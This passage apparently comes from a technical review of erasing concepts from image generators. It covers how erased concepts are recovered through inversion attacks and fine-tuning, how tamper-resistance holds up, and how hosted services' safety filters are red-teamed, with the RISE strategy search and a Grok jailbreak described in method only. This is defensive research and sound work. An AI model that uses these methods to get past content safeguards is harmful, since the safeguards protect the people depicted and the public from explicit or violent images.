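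TINA+ adds a check on whether the path from picture to noise looks like one that a diffusion model would follow. If z₀ is the clean latent, z the latent at some noise level and D the number of values in it, the sum of the squared values should on average be

‖z‖² ≈ ᾱ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ)D

where ᾱ falls from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. Suppose a latent has 1,000 values and the squares of the clean ones add up to 600. The sum should be about 800 when ᾱ is 0.5, and should approach 1,000 as the noise takes over. On the untrained network, the sum fell when it should have risen. TINA+ penalises paths on which the sum drops far below the expected value, and also skips the first few backward steps, where small errors matter most. With these changes, it recovered nothing from the untrained network.

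TINA+ still recovered churches with an average success rate of 89.5% across eight erasure methods, compared with 49.75% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The difference was largest for the erasure methods that best resist text attacks. TINA+ recovered churches in 92% of cases after AdvUnlearn and 78% after STEREO. Xiang and colleagues also used ESD to remove parachutes from PixArt, a transformer-based generator. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 pictures.

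An untrained network is a weak control, though, because it can't draw anything. An erased model can still draw buildings, windows and sky, and might be able to reconstruct a church from them if the starting noise supplies the arrangement. Image-editing programs use inversion in much this way to reproduce a user's photographs, which may show people and objects the model has never seen.

A stricter control would be a well-trained model that had never learned the concept. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 could be tested on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that Creţu and colleagues chose because it was too new to be in the training data. If TINA+ recovered Sprigatito as easily as an erased church, recovering the church would be weak evidence of what the erasure left behind. So far, the TINA+ results show that erased models differ from an untrained network, but not that they differ from a model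 trained on perfectly filtered data.

### Erasure that targets the picture

Some newer methods try to prevent an erased concept from being recovered from noise. Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, which finds the part of the unfinished picture most closely linked to the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In their hardest test, this reduced recovery from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. But IRECE works during generation, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

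Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, change the weights instead. They pair each picture that shows the concept with an edited copy that doesn't, such as a Van Gogh painting and a realistic version of the same scene. They add noise to the original and train the model to remove it in a way that leads to the copy. If α and σ are the proportions of picture and noise in the mixture, the model's new target is

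target = ε + (α/σ)(z_original − z_copy)

The first term is the noise actually added, and the second is the scaled difference between the two pictures, so the model learns to remove the concept as if it were part of the noise. Suppose α is 0.8, σ is 0.6, the noise is 0.5, and one value is 1.0 in the original and 0.4 in the copy. The target is then 0.5 + (0.8 / 0.6) × (1.0 − 0.4) = 1.3. Removing this much noise instead of 0.5 gives 0.4, the value in the copy.

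The training applies this target both with the original prompt and with an empty one. The empty prompt was essential. TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases when Xiang and colleagues trained with only the original prompt, compared with 2% when they trained with only the empty one. A further term limits the damage to other pictures by keeping the model's predictions for the edited copies close to those of the original model.

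The table shows how often a style classifier recognised Van Gogh in their tests.

| Erasure method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| RECE | 18% | 64% | 40% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

VisualErase, which is trained without using any attacks, resisted four other text attacks equally well. The edited model still draws other subjects about as well as before, so VisualErase also shows that TINA+ doesn't simply reproduce a picture through any competent model.

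But these results don't show that VisualErase destroyed the concept. To turn a Van Gogh into a realistic scene, the network has to respond differently to Van Gogh's style than to other styles, so it must retain some information about how that style looks. In Lu and colleagues' terms, this may be avoidance that starts from the picture instead of the prompt. When Xiang and colleagues erased nudity, the model sometimes drew a censor-like blur where exposed skin would have been, which looks more like suppressing the concept than losing it. For someone who wants to stop certain pictures from appearing, the difference between suppressing a concept and destroying it matters only if another probe gets past the suppression.

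HiRM, the method of Lee and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and edits only the first block of the text encoder. They tested it against three text attacks, including Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, and also used Ring-A-Bell as a defence. To erase nudity, they take the encoder's output for a prompt, subtract the direction that Ring-A-Bell finds for nudity, and train the encoder to produce the result.

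HiRM leaves the denoising network unchanged, so it can't have removed that network's ability to draw the concept. AdvUnlearn, which also works best on the text encoder, reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success with Van Gogh from 96% to 2%, but TINA+'s only from 76% to 68%. HiRM would therefore probably also do badly against a probe that, like TINA+, starts from noise, unless a developer combined it with an edit to the denoising network. Lee and colleagues found that such combinations made erasure more robust.

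### The detector as judge

All these percentages depend on the program that decides whether a picture shows the concept. In their tests of *VisualErase*, Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet, the detector used for many published results on nudity, flagged 36 of 118 pictures after an UnlearnDiffAtk attack. A stricter test, which combined NudeNet's score with two questions to the image filter LlavaGuard, flagged none. NudeNet had flagged blurred patches, men's bare chests, suits of armour and puppets.

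The stricter judge makes mistakes in the other direction. On 83 pictures that the researchers had labelled, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity. The choice of judge affects some conclusions more than others. Against VisualErase, TINA+'s success rate was 19.5% according to NudeNet and 0% according to the stricter judge. STEREO gave little or no protection against TINA+ by either standard, with success rates of 97.5% and 47.5%, compared with 100% and 42.4% for the unedited model.

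Classifiers for harmless concepts have similar faults. A celebrity detector counted eight attacks on VisualErase as successful, but when Xiang and colleagues looked at the pictures, none resembled the singer they were meant to show. The standard classifier for tench, a freshwater fish, often mislabelled other fish, blurred objects and people fishing as tench, so Xiang and colleagues didn't calculate a success rate for it. Tench is still one of the test concepts in the studies by Pham and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, and in the tests of TINA+.

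Classifier scores can also make a successful recovery look like a failure. Pham and colleagues report that when they used concept inversion after ESD, the classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.2% of pictures. The rate for the unedited model was just 6.4%, so the learned vector had restored almost everything the classifier could detect.

It is risky to compare figures from different studies because their judges, test concepts and settings differ. Three groups tested UCE with vectors learned on the edited model. Pham and colleagues recovered erased objects in 59.4% of pictures, and Lu and colleagues recovered objects and styles in 71.2%, both using classifiers that give each picture a single best label. Weng and colleagues reported 90.4%, using broader categories and a detector that can find the object anywhere in the picture. All three found UCE's edit easy to get around, but a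 new method with a 60% recovery rate could be better or worse than UCE, depending on the test.

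## Does erasure survive further training?

Textual inversion and similar probes leave an erased model's weights unchanged, but people who download an open-weight model can also train it further, which can undo the erasure. A user who fine-tunes the model on harmless pictures, such as photos of a pet, may bring the concept back by accident. Someone who wants the concept back can fine-tune the model on pictures that show it, and an erasure that survives harmless fine-tuning may still fail against this.

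### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named the accidental return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The targets were 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, objects (cars, ships and birds) and unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen concepts of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities.

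Besides ESD and UCE, the tests covered five newer methods. MACE combines a formula like UCE's with LoRA training, and SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. SalUn and SHS identify and retrain the weights that matter most to the concept. EraseDiff combines erasing the concept and preserving the model's other abilities in one nested training problem.

The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures in which an automatic judge found the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning.

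| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | Not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
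| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

After further training, ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects almost disappeared, and EraseDiff's erasure of objects went from nearly perfect to ineffective. MACE lost a good part of its effect on celebrities but none of its effect on objects, and UCE barely changed on any task. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, only 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures brought some of them back. With ESD, concepts returned more strongly as more of them were erased, but the other six methods showed no such pattern.

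Some of these figures are weaker evidence than others. SalUn had hardly erased the objects before further training, and the Iron Man results varied a lot between runs. The unsafe-content results rely on a classifier called Q16, which Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) replaced in their own tests in *SPQR* because of doubts about its reliability.

The paper calls the fine-tuning pictures "unrelated", but portraits of other celebrities have a lot in common with portraits of the erased ones. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used pictures much further from the target, erasing guns and then fine-tuning the model on four pictures of a dog. When guns had been erased with ESD, fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a popular method for teaching a model one subject, raised the success rate of ordinary prompts for a gun from 2% to 24%. That is a failure, but a much smaller one than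 ESD's 95.0% on celebrities. The studies differ in other ways too, so the gap is only a hint that closely related pictures undo more of the erasure.

Users often fine-tune a model on harmless pictures that are related to what the developer erased. Alam and colleagues give the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on classical sculpture or beach photography after its developer has erased nudity. They call this person an "unintentional attacker". In their tests, harmless fine-tuning often weakened a model's safeguards while its pictures remained good, so the user might not notice. They saw the same kinds of failure in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to older models.

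The fine-tuning method also matters. Alam and colleagues found that most of the safeguards that initially worked well held up better under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. The other results fit this pattern. After ESD, guns returned for 6% of prompts with LoRA, compared with 24% with DreamBooth, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found no resurgence when they applied LoRA after UCE.

### Erased concepts under other prompts

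An erased concept can also return when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase cars and four other kinds of object from a model, but not aeroplanes. After they fine-tuned the model on other objects, a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car. They found this "incidental" resurgence with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD on at least one of two object tasks, but not with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff. The methods that best resisted ordinary resurgence did not resist this kind.

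Incidental resurgence is harder for developers to test for, because a test that uses only the concept's name and its synonyms will miss it. A prompt filter would not normally block it either, because the prompt can be as harmless as a request for an aeroplane.

### Why harmless pictures can bring a concept back

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, in which a single table of weights W multiplies a noisy picture to predict its noise. Certain directions in the space of pictures represent the erased concept, and after a perfect erasure, W produces no output along them. Fine-tuning then adjusts W using gradients calculated from the new pictures. If those gradients overlap with the concept's directions, fine-tuning begins to restore the concept.

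The paper gives a lower limit on the part of the gradient that lies along the forgotten directions:

gradient ≥ 2√(1 − ᾱ) × √γ

As before, ᾱ falls from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. The overlap γ is 0 if the fine-tuning directions are at right angles to the forgotten ones and 1 if they coincide. With one direction of each kind, √γ is the cosine of the angle between them. A further formula gives the smallest resulting change in the weights:

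change ≥ 2√(1 − ᾱ) × √γ / (ᾱλ + 1 − ᾱ)

Here λ measures how much the fine-tuning pictures vary along the forgotten directions. Suppose √γ is 0.1, which means the directions are about 84 degrees apart, and ᾱ is 0.9. The gradient is then at least 0.063. If λ is 1, the change in the weights is also at least 0.063. But if the pictures hardly vary along the forgotten directions, so that λ is 0.01, the change is at least 0.58. Such pictures do little to limit changes along those directions, so even a small gradient can change the weights a lot.

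Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever there is any overlap between the fine-tuning directions and the forgotten ones. Their formulas don't quite support this, even for the simple model. The formulas use a quantity, γ, defined by the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least with the forgotten ones. If just one fine-tuning direction is at right angles to all the forgotten ones, γ is zero and the formulas don't guarantee any resurgence, however much the other directions overlap. This always happens when there are more fine-tuning directions than forgotten ones. The analysis gives a plausible mechanism for resurgence, but it can't predict how much of a concept will return in a real generator, which is also far from linear.

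### The puzzle of UCE

UCE held up best under harmless fine-tuning, although textual inversion, which doesn't need the erased name, easily gets around it. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE resists resurgence because its formula sends the erased name directly to a broader concept, such as "a celebrity", and changes only the cross-attention tables. The location of the edit can't be the whole explanation, because in their main tests ESD also changed mostly cross-attention layers, yet it lost nearly all of its effect. The direct replacement may matter more. The captions on fine-tuning pictures don't contain the erased name, so training on them may do little to change what that name produces.

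In other cases, UCE seems stable because it had erased very little, which left little for fine-tuning to bring back. After UCE, the judge still found unsafe content in 64.9% of pictures made from prompts that the dataset's labels rated at least 70% likely to produce something inappropriate. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) reports the same for golf balls, which a classifier still recognised in 80% of pictures after UCE.

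One test therefore can't certify an erasure method, because even two attacks of the same type can give opposite results. Li and colleagues tried two programs that search for prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, on the model from which ESD had erased guns. After DreamBooth fine-tuning on the dog, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 20% to 51%, but P4D's fell from 47% to 24%. A developer who ran only P4D would have concluded that fine-tuning made the erasure stronger. Tests with a fixed set of starting noises can also miss failures that other noises would reveal, as *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) shows.

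### Deliberate relearning

Someone can also try to restore an erased concept deliberately. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested this on models edited with UCE and ESD, assuming an attacker with the weights and modest computing power. One attack trains the model on a few pictures of the concept. The other runs ESD's training in reverse, so that the concept's name again pulls the picture towards the concept. They report that light fine-tuning often restored erased concepts in convincing detail, and they conclude that UCE and ESD suppress a concept without eliminating it.

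The attacks don't fully support that conclusion because both, like textual inversion, supply information about the concept. One uses example pictures, and the other uses noise predictions that, in the paper's notation, come from the original model. To find out how much an erased model retains, researchers would need to compare how quickly it relearns a concept with how quickly a similar model learns it for the first time.

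The source of the information matters less to a developer who wants to prevent certain pictures. Liu and Zhang also point out that erasure conflicts with personalisation, because the techniques that let users add their own pets or products to a model can also restore what the developer removed. Blocking all such training would take away one of the main reasons to use an open-weight model.

### Making erasure resist fine-tuning

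The simplest proposal for making erasure more durable, from *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), is to keep the safeguard in a separate LoRA. Whoever fine-tunes the model detaches the LoRA first and reattaches it afterwards, so the new training can't alter it. This could work well for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, since the company controls both steps. With an open-weight model, it depends entirely on the user's cooperation.

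Li and colleagues instead change where the erasure takes place, using a method called SHACE. They fine-tuned an ordinary model in several ways and identified the 30 cross-attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) whose output changed least. They also found that when someone fine-tunes an erased model, these heads end up closer to their original behaviour than other heads do. SHACE therefore does not change these heads and makes the erasure in the remaining weights.

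Without this restriction, the same training erased guns completely on ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning on the dog brought them back for 34% of the prompts. With SHACE, they came back for 6%. The paper's controls complicate the theory about stable heads, because guns returned for only 4% of prompts when Li and colleagues protected 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones. For ordinary prompts, it seems to matter that some heads stay unchanged, but not which ones.

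The choice of heads made more difference against UnlearnDiffAtk. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in 16% of cases with the stable heads protected, 42% with the random heads and 38% with the least stable ones. But most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10%, 34% and 28%. SHACE's advantage may therefore come more from better initial erasure than from greater durability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor any similar method can guarantee protection against someone who trains on the erased concept.

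Meta-Unlearning, which Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, introduced, is meant for that harder case. It rehearses the attack during training. The program fine-tunes a copy of the erased model on the unwanted concept and then adjusts the model so that this fine-tuning will work badly. For a small training step τ, this approximately means minimising

−L_c + τ‖g_c‖² + τζ(g_c · g_r)

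L_c is the model's error on the concept, g_c is the gradient of that error, g_r is the gradient of the error on related harmless concepts, and ζ is the weight of the last term. The first term keeps the error on the concept high. The second makes the gradient of that error small, so that relearning is slow. The last term pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so that relearning the concept damages the related concepts. Suppose g_c is (1, 0) and g_r is (−0.5, 0.5). A training step of 0.1 against g_c lowers the error on the concept by about 0.1 and raises the error on the related concepts by about 0.05. Retraining such a model to draw nudity should therefore make it worse at drawing skin.

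Aladawi and colleagues compared Meta-Unlearning with their own method, PGU, which strengthens a model after erasure. PGU first records how the model's layers respond to harmless things that resemble the erased concept, such as ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs for a golf ball. It then trains the model for another 100 steps, removing from each update the part that would alter those responses.

Both methods were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 through ten successive stages of fine-tuning, using pictures less and less related to the erased concept. A concept counted as having returned when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and their CLIP score was close to that of the original model's pictures.

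| Protection added to ESD-u | Van Gogh's style returned | Highest recognition of Van Gogh | Golf balls returned | Highest recognition of golf balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stage 6 | 71.4% | Stage 1 | 75.0% |
| PGU | Never | 28.6% | Stage 4 | 40.0% |
| Meta-Unlearning | Stage 7 | 35.2% | Never | 22.5% |

PGU kept Van Gogh's style from returning but only delayed golf balls, while Meta-Unlearning did the reverse. Aladawi and colleagues think this is because a style is spread over many layers and an object is stored more compactly. That may be right, but they tested only one style and one object. PGU's success with Van Gogh was also narrow, since recognition peaked 1.4 percentage points below the threshold. When ESD-x was used to erase golf balls, they returned at stage 4 with or without PGU.

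The paper claims PGU guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. But PGU restricts only the developer's 100 training steps. A user who fine-tunes the model afterwards can change the weights in any direction, and the return of the golf balls shows that the guarantee doesn't hold. PGU's main practical advantage is that it takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for Meta-Unlearning, and needs less than a third as much memory.

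### Evidence from language models

Research on deliberate tampering is more advanced for language models than for image generators. The results may not carry over exactly, but in both cases an attacker with the weights tries to restore something the developer removed.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Developers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. One reason is that developers tend to train a defence against a narrow range of attacks, a weakness Meta-Unlearning might share.

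Leaving harmful material out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with and without text related to biological threats, and the filtered model resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training, but it also removed many harmless documents. The filtered model could still answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a relevant textbook passage or paper. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, add that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

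They also report that the effects of filtering last longer when it removes a whole field of science than when it removes a narrow topic or a simple tendency such as toxicity. This may help explain why the filtered image models that Creţu and colleagues tested were so easy to fine-tune, since their training data still contained concepts closely related to the missing one.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute what *Deep Ignorance* showed. Their argument relies on how different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. An attention layer multiplies "queries" by "keys", so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves the model's answers unchanged, but may change how fast it learns.

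Suppose training needs to increase the product of one query weight q and one key weight k. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both weights are 1 and the step size is 0.01, one step adds 0.01 to each, which raises the product by about 0.02. Rescaling the weights to q = 2 and k = 0.5 adds no information and leaves the product at 1, but one step now adds 0.005 to q and 0.02 to k, which raises the product by about 0.04. The rescaled version therefore learns about twice as fast.

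Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to the *Deep Ignorance* models and then trained them on biology questions for 293 steps. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, then rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the advantage of filtering. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own, but they limit this finding to these runs and this amount of training.

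The table doesn't settle the dispute. On new questions, which better show whether a model has learned the subject, the rescaled model was still six percentage points behind the unfiltered one, though results varied enough between runs that the gap could be chance. The table also compares a filtered model that the researchers had sped up with an unfiltered model in its original form. By their own argument, a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. And 293 steps is a small fraction of the training the filtered model is supposed to withstand.

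Their mathematical point is more secure. Take a model that outputs a × x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is x. At a = 0 the output is always zero, so it reveals nothing about the answer. But a single training step of size 1 changes a to 1, and the model is then always right. A model can therefore have no trace of an ability and still learn it almost immediately, because everything else it needs is already in place. Even if researchers proved that an image generator retained nothing of an erased concept, they would still have to measure how quickly it could relearn the concept.

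Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a way to remove one ability from a finished language model so that the removal would survive tampering and leave related abilities intact. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements. In one set of experiments, they tried to remove the programming language Perl while keeping Python and Bash. When they edited every layer, the share of Perl problems solved declined gradually, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. The sudden drop made it hard to stop at the right moment, and many of these runs damaged Bash before removing enough Perl.

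Editing a single layer was much more precise. In all five runs, Proud and Fram reached their target for Perl without exceeding their limits on damage to other abilities. But in every run, training on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance.

They also found that testing a model only after its numbers have been rounded can make it look safer than it is. Developers usually train a model with high-precision numbers and release it with rounded ones. In the gentlest attack on a model that had lost its ability in Perl, rounding removed about 82% of the recovered ability, so someone who tested only the rounded model might have thought the attack had failed. An attacker could avoid this loss by training more aggressively, since stronger updates survived rounding almost intact.

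## How often do filters fail on hosted services, alone and combined?

Filters should work best on a hosted service, where users can't switch them off or fine-tune the model. How often they fail depends partly on the user, since some people ask for a forbidden picture in plain words and others keep rewording the request until it gets through.

The result also depends on how often the generator produces risky pictures in the first place. *InGuard* (2026) reports these rates for five recent image models, according to an automatic judge. Depending on the model, prompts for pornography produced it in 30.5% to 76.9% of pictures, and prompts for gore produced it in 71.7% to 91.0%. Harmless prompts also produced risky pictures, at rates between 0.03% and 3.20%. Some of these may be mistakes by the judge, but a prompt filter can't stop the real ones because the prompts are harmless. In the earlier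 example of a million requests, 999,000 were harmless. If only 0.12% of those produced a sexual picture, the lowest such rate among the five models, there would be about 1,200 sexual pictures, compared with 1,000 harmful requests in total.

### Plain requests

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared filters on 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, from explicit sexual content to company logos. They started with 12,251 prompts, used a language model to make each one clearer, then dropped near-duplicates and prompts that failed to produce the intended content in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. The remaining prompts therefore describe risky content openly and usually produce it.

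The researchers added each filter to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and made two pictures per prompt. A filter failed on a prompt if at least one risky picture got through. A small multimodal model judged the pictures. It was given the details to look for in each one and recognised risky pictures with 91.8% accuracy. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced a risky picture.

| Filter | All 14 categories | Explicit sexual content | Blood | Logos | Political figures |
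|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 67.6% | 73.7% | 91.4% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| Text classifier | 24.7% | 1.3% | 26.1% | 62.7% | 30.7% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% | 17.2% | 67.0% | 73.7% | 91.2% |
| Q16, a general image classifier | 51.0% | 83.4% | 18.0% | 72.0% | 75.7% |
| All four | 8.9% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.3% | 17.7% |

(The 24.7% is the mean of the text classifier's 14 category results. The published table gives 17.0%, which doesn't match them.)

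The miss rate is each of these figures divided by the share of prompts that produced a risky picture without a filter. The keyword list missed 11.9 out of 79.0, or about 15%, and all four filters together missed about 11%. The image classifier for sexual content missed about 18% of the explicit prompts. Its miss rate per picture was probably lower, because each prompt produced two pictures and missing either one counted as a failure. If both pictures were risky and its mistakes were independent, a 9% miss rate per picture would produce failures on nearly 18% of prompts.

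Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk is generally easier to detect in a prompt than in a picture. Their results support this only for plain requests. They had made the prompts clearer themselves, and they wrote the keyword list for the same categories they tested. The image classifiers had to judge content they weren't trained to recognise, such as logos. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, however, the image check caught more violations than the prompt check. Both checks were based on OpenAI's own policies.

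The benchmark also tested an old open-weight model with public filters, so its 11% doesn't describe any hosted service. In OpenAI's own tests, its two checks together missed 3.9% of violating pictures, and a service that keeps improving its filters ought to do better than a set of public ones. But OpenAI wrote its test prompts in advance and didn't adapt them to what the checks blocked.

### Requests written to evade the filters

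A prompt can produce an unsafe picture without asking for one. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Inel and colleagues (2024) set up a public challenge to collect prompts that do this for reasons not obvious from the text. They relied on volunteers because they thought human creativity was well suited to finding such prompts.

Programs can also find prompts that get past filters. Zhang and colleagues ran five automatic attacks against their four filters. The keyword list had been the best filter on plain requests, but it often failed against an attack that replaces listed words with invented ones. The text classifier detected most of those prompts but did badly against attacks that use a language model to describe the content indirectly. Using all four filters together helped, although some attacks still succeeded.

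An attack on one service may also work on another. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Mindgard got graphic pictures from Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, with a prompt that had already worked on ChatGPT. The simple prompt never explicitly requested sexual or violent content.

A few successes like these show that a service can fail, but not how often. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the failure rates of three image generators: OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, and Google's Nano Banana 2. These services filter prompts and finished pictures, and their developers also trained the generators to avoid prohibited content, so an attack had to get past all the safeguards.

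The researchers, from the company White Circle, used a language model to propose general strategies for writing prompts. Their program tested each strategy on the service, kept the ones that worked best and used the language model to generate variations. Most earlier attacks reworded one prompt at a time, so they stayed close to their starting prompts. White Circle is withholding the strategies and the successful prompts, and says it coordinates with the affected companies before publication.

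### What counts as a success

Earlier studies reported high success rates for attacks on DALL·E 3, including 31% for RPG-RT and 86% for FGPI. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspected that much of this apparent success came from errors by the automatic judges. They labelled about 1,300 pictures by hand as non-violating, borderline or explicit violations, and counted only the explicit violations as successes.

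Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored each picture from 0 to 1 against strict criteria written for each category, and pictures scoring at least 0.7 became candidates. For nudity in DALL·E 3 pictures, 67% of Gemini's candidates were real violations, and it found 70% of the violations in the sample. InternVL2, a judge that earlier studies had used, found 79%, but only 35% of the pictures it flagged were violations. NudeNet, the nudity detector used in many erasure studies, found 8% of the violations.

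The measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. With NudeNet as the judge, RPG-RT appeared to succeed against DALL·E 3 on 17 of 33 prompts, but the researchers' calibrated judge accepted only 3 of the 990 pictures. Three other methods succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on open models, as their inventors had reported, but never against DALL·E 3. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, because the researchers had to rebuild several of them without the original code or starting prompts. Operators may also have blocked some of those prompts since.

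The human labels on the pictures have limits too. The labellers belonged to the research team and had little guidance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 for hate.

### What got through

The program first generated 2,500 pictures on each service while searching for strategies, then another 1,500 using the best five. It made three pictures from every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one was a violation. The nudity figures include only violations that a person confirmed.

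| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, during the search | 5.2% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Nudity, with the best strategies | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 resisted best on nudity, with attacks succeeding on 3.3% of prompts. If the outcomes for the three pictures from each prompt were independent, that would correspond to about 1.1% of pictures. Leonardo.ai, another hosted service, did much worse, with a confirmed attack success rate of 40.1% during the search.

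Most of the figures for the other four categories are estimates. Each is the share of prompts that Gemini flagged, multiplied by the share of its flags that proved correct in a labelled sample. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, Gemini flagged 54.9% of prompts, but only 38% of its flags in the sample were correct, which gives an estimate of 20.9%. For hate and suicide on the two newer models, this correction relies on one person's labels for 30 flagged pictures per test. The high rates for hate are therefore less certain than those for nudity, though the researchers confirmed violations in every category on every service.

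OpenAI's results look much better. For one of its ChatGPT Images 2.5 models, fewer than 1% of hate prompts and fewer than 1% of violence prompts ended with a violating picture on the screen. The model is newer than GPT-Image-2, and White Circle's criteria may differ from OpenAI's policy. White Circle also allowed three pictures per prompt and searched for weaknesses, while OpenAI ran a fixed test. Both sets of results can be right, because a system may handle nearly all the prompts its developer thought of and still have weaknesses that a determined search will find.

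White Circle also tested a stricter filter by placing OpenAI's moderation classifier before and after an open model, FLUX.2-klein, and lowering its threshold for blocking sexual content from 0.85 to 0.05. Two older attack methods, trained with the calibrated judge, succeeded on 8.3% and 13.0% of pictures at the lenient threshold and on none at the strict one. But RISE still succeeded on about 4.8% of prompts at the strict threshold, as judged by Gemini.

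### The arithmetic of layers

An operator can put several imperfect safeguards in a row. Suppose a prompt filter misses 10% of harmful requests, an erased model still draws the concept for 20% of them, and an image filter misses 5% of the resulting pictures. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 pass the prompt filter. The erased model draws the concept for 20 of these, and the image filter misses one. The failure rate of the whole system is

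0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

This assumes that each safeguard does as well on the requests that reach it as on harmful requests in general. The rates that really matter are conditional:

P(all fail) = P(prompt filter fails) × P(model fails, given that the prompt filter failed) × P(image filter fails, given that both failed)

If the same requests defeat every safeguard, adding more safeguards helps little. In the worst case, the system does only as well as its best layer. The 50 requests in 1,000 that would get past the image filter are then also among the 100 that get past the prompt filter and the 200 for which the erased model draws the concept, so all 50 (5%) get through. In an intermediate case, the erased model might draw the concept for 50% of the requests that passed the prompt filter, and the image filter might miss 30% of those pictures. The total would then be 0.10 × 0.50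 × 0.30 = 1.5%, fifteen times the result of multiplying the layers' separate failure rates.

### How much failures overlap in practice

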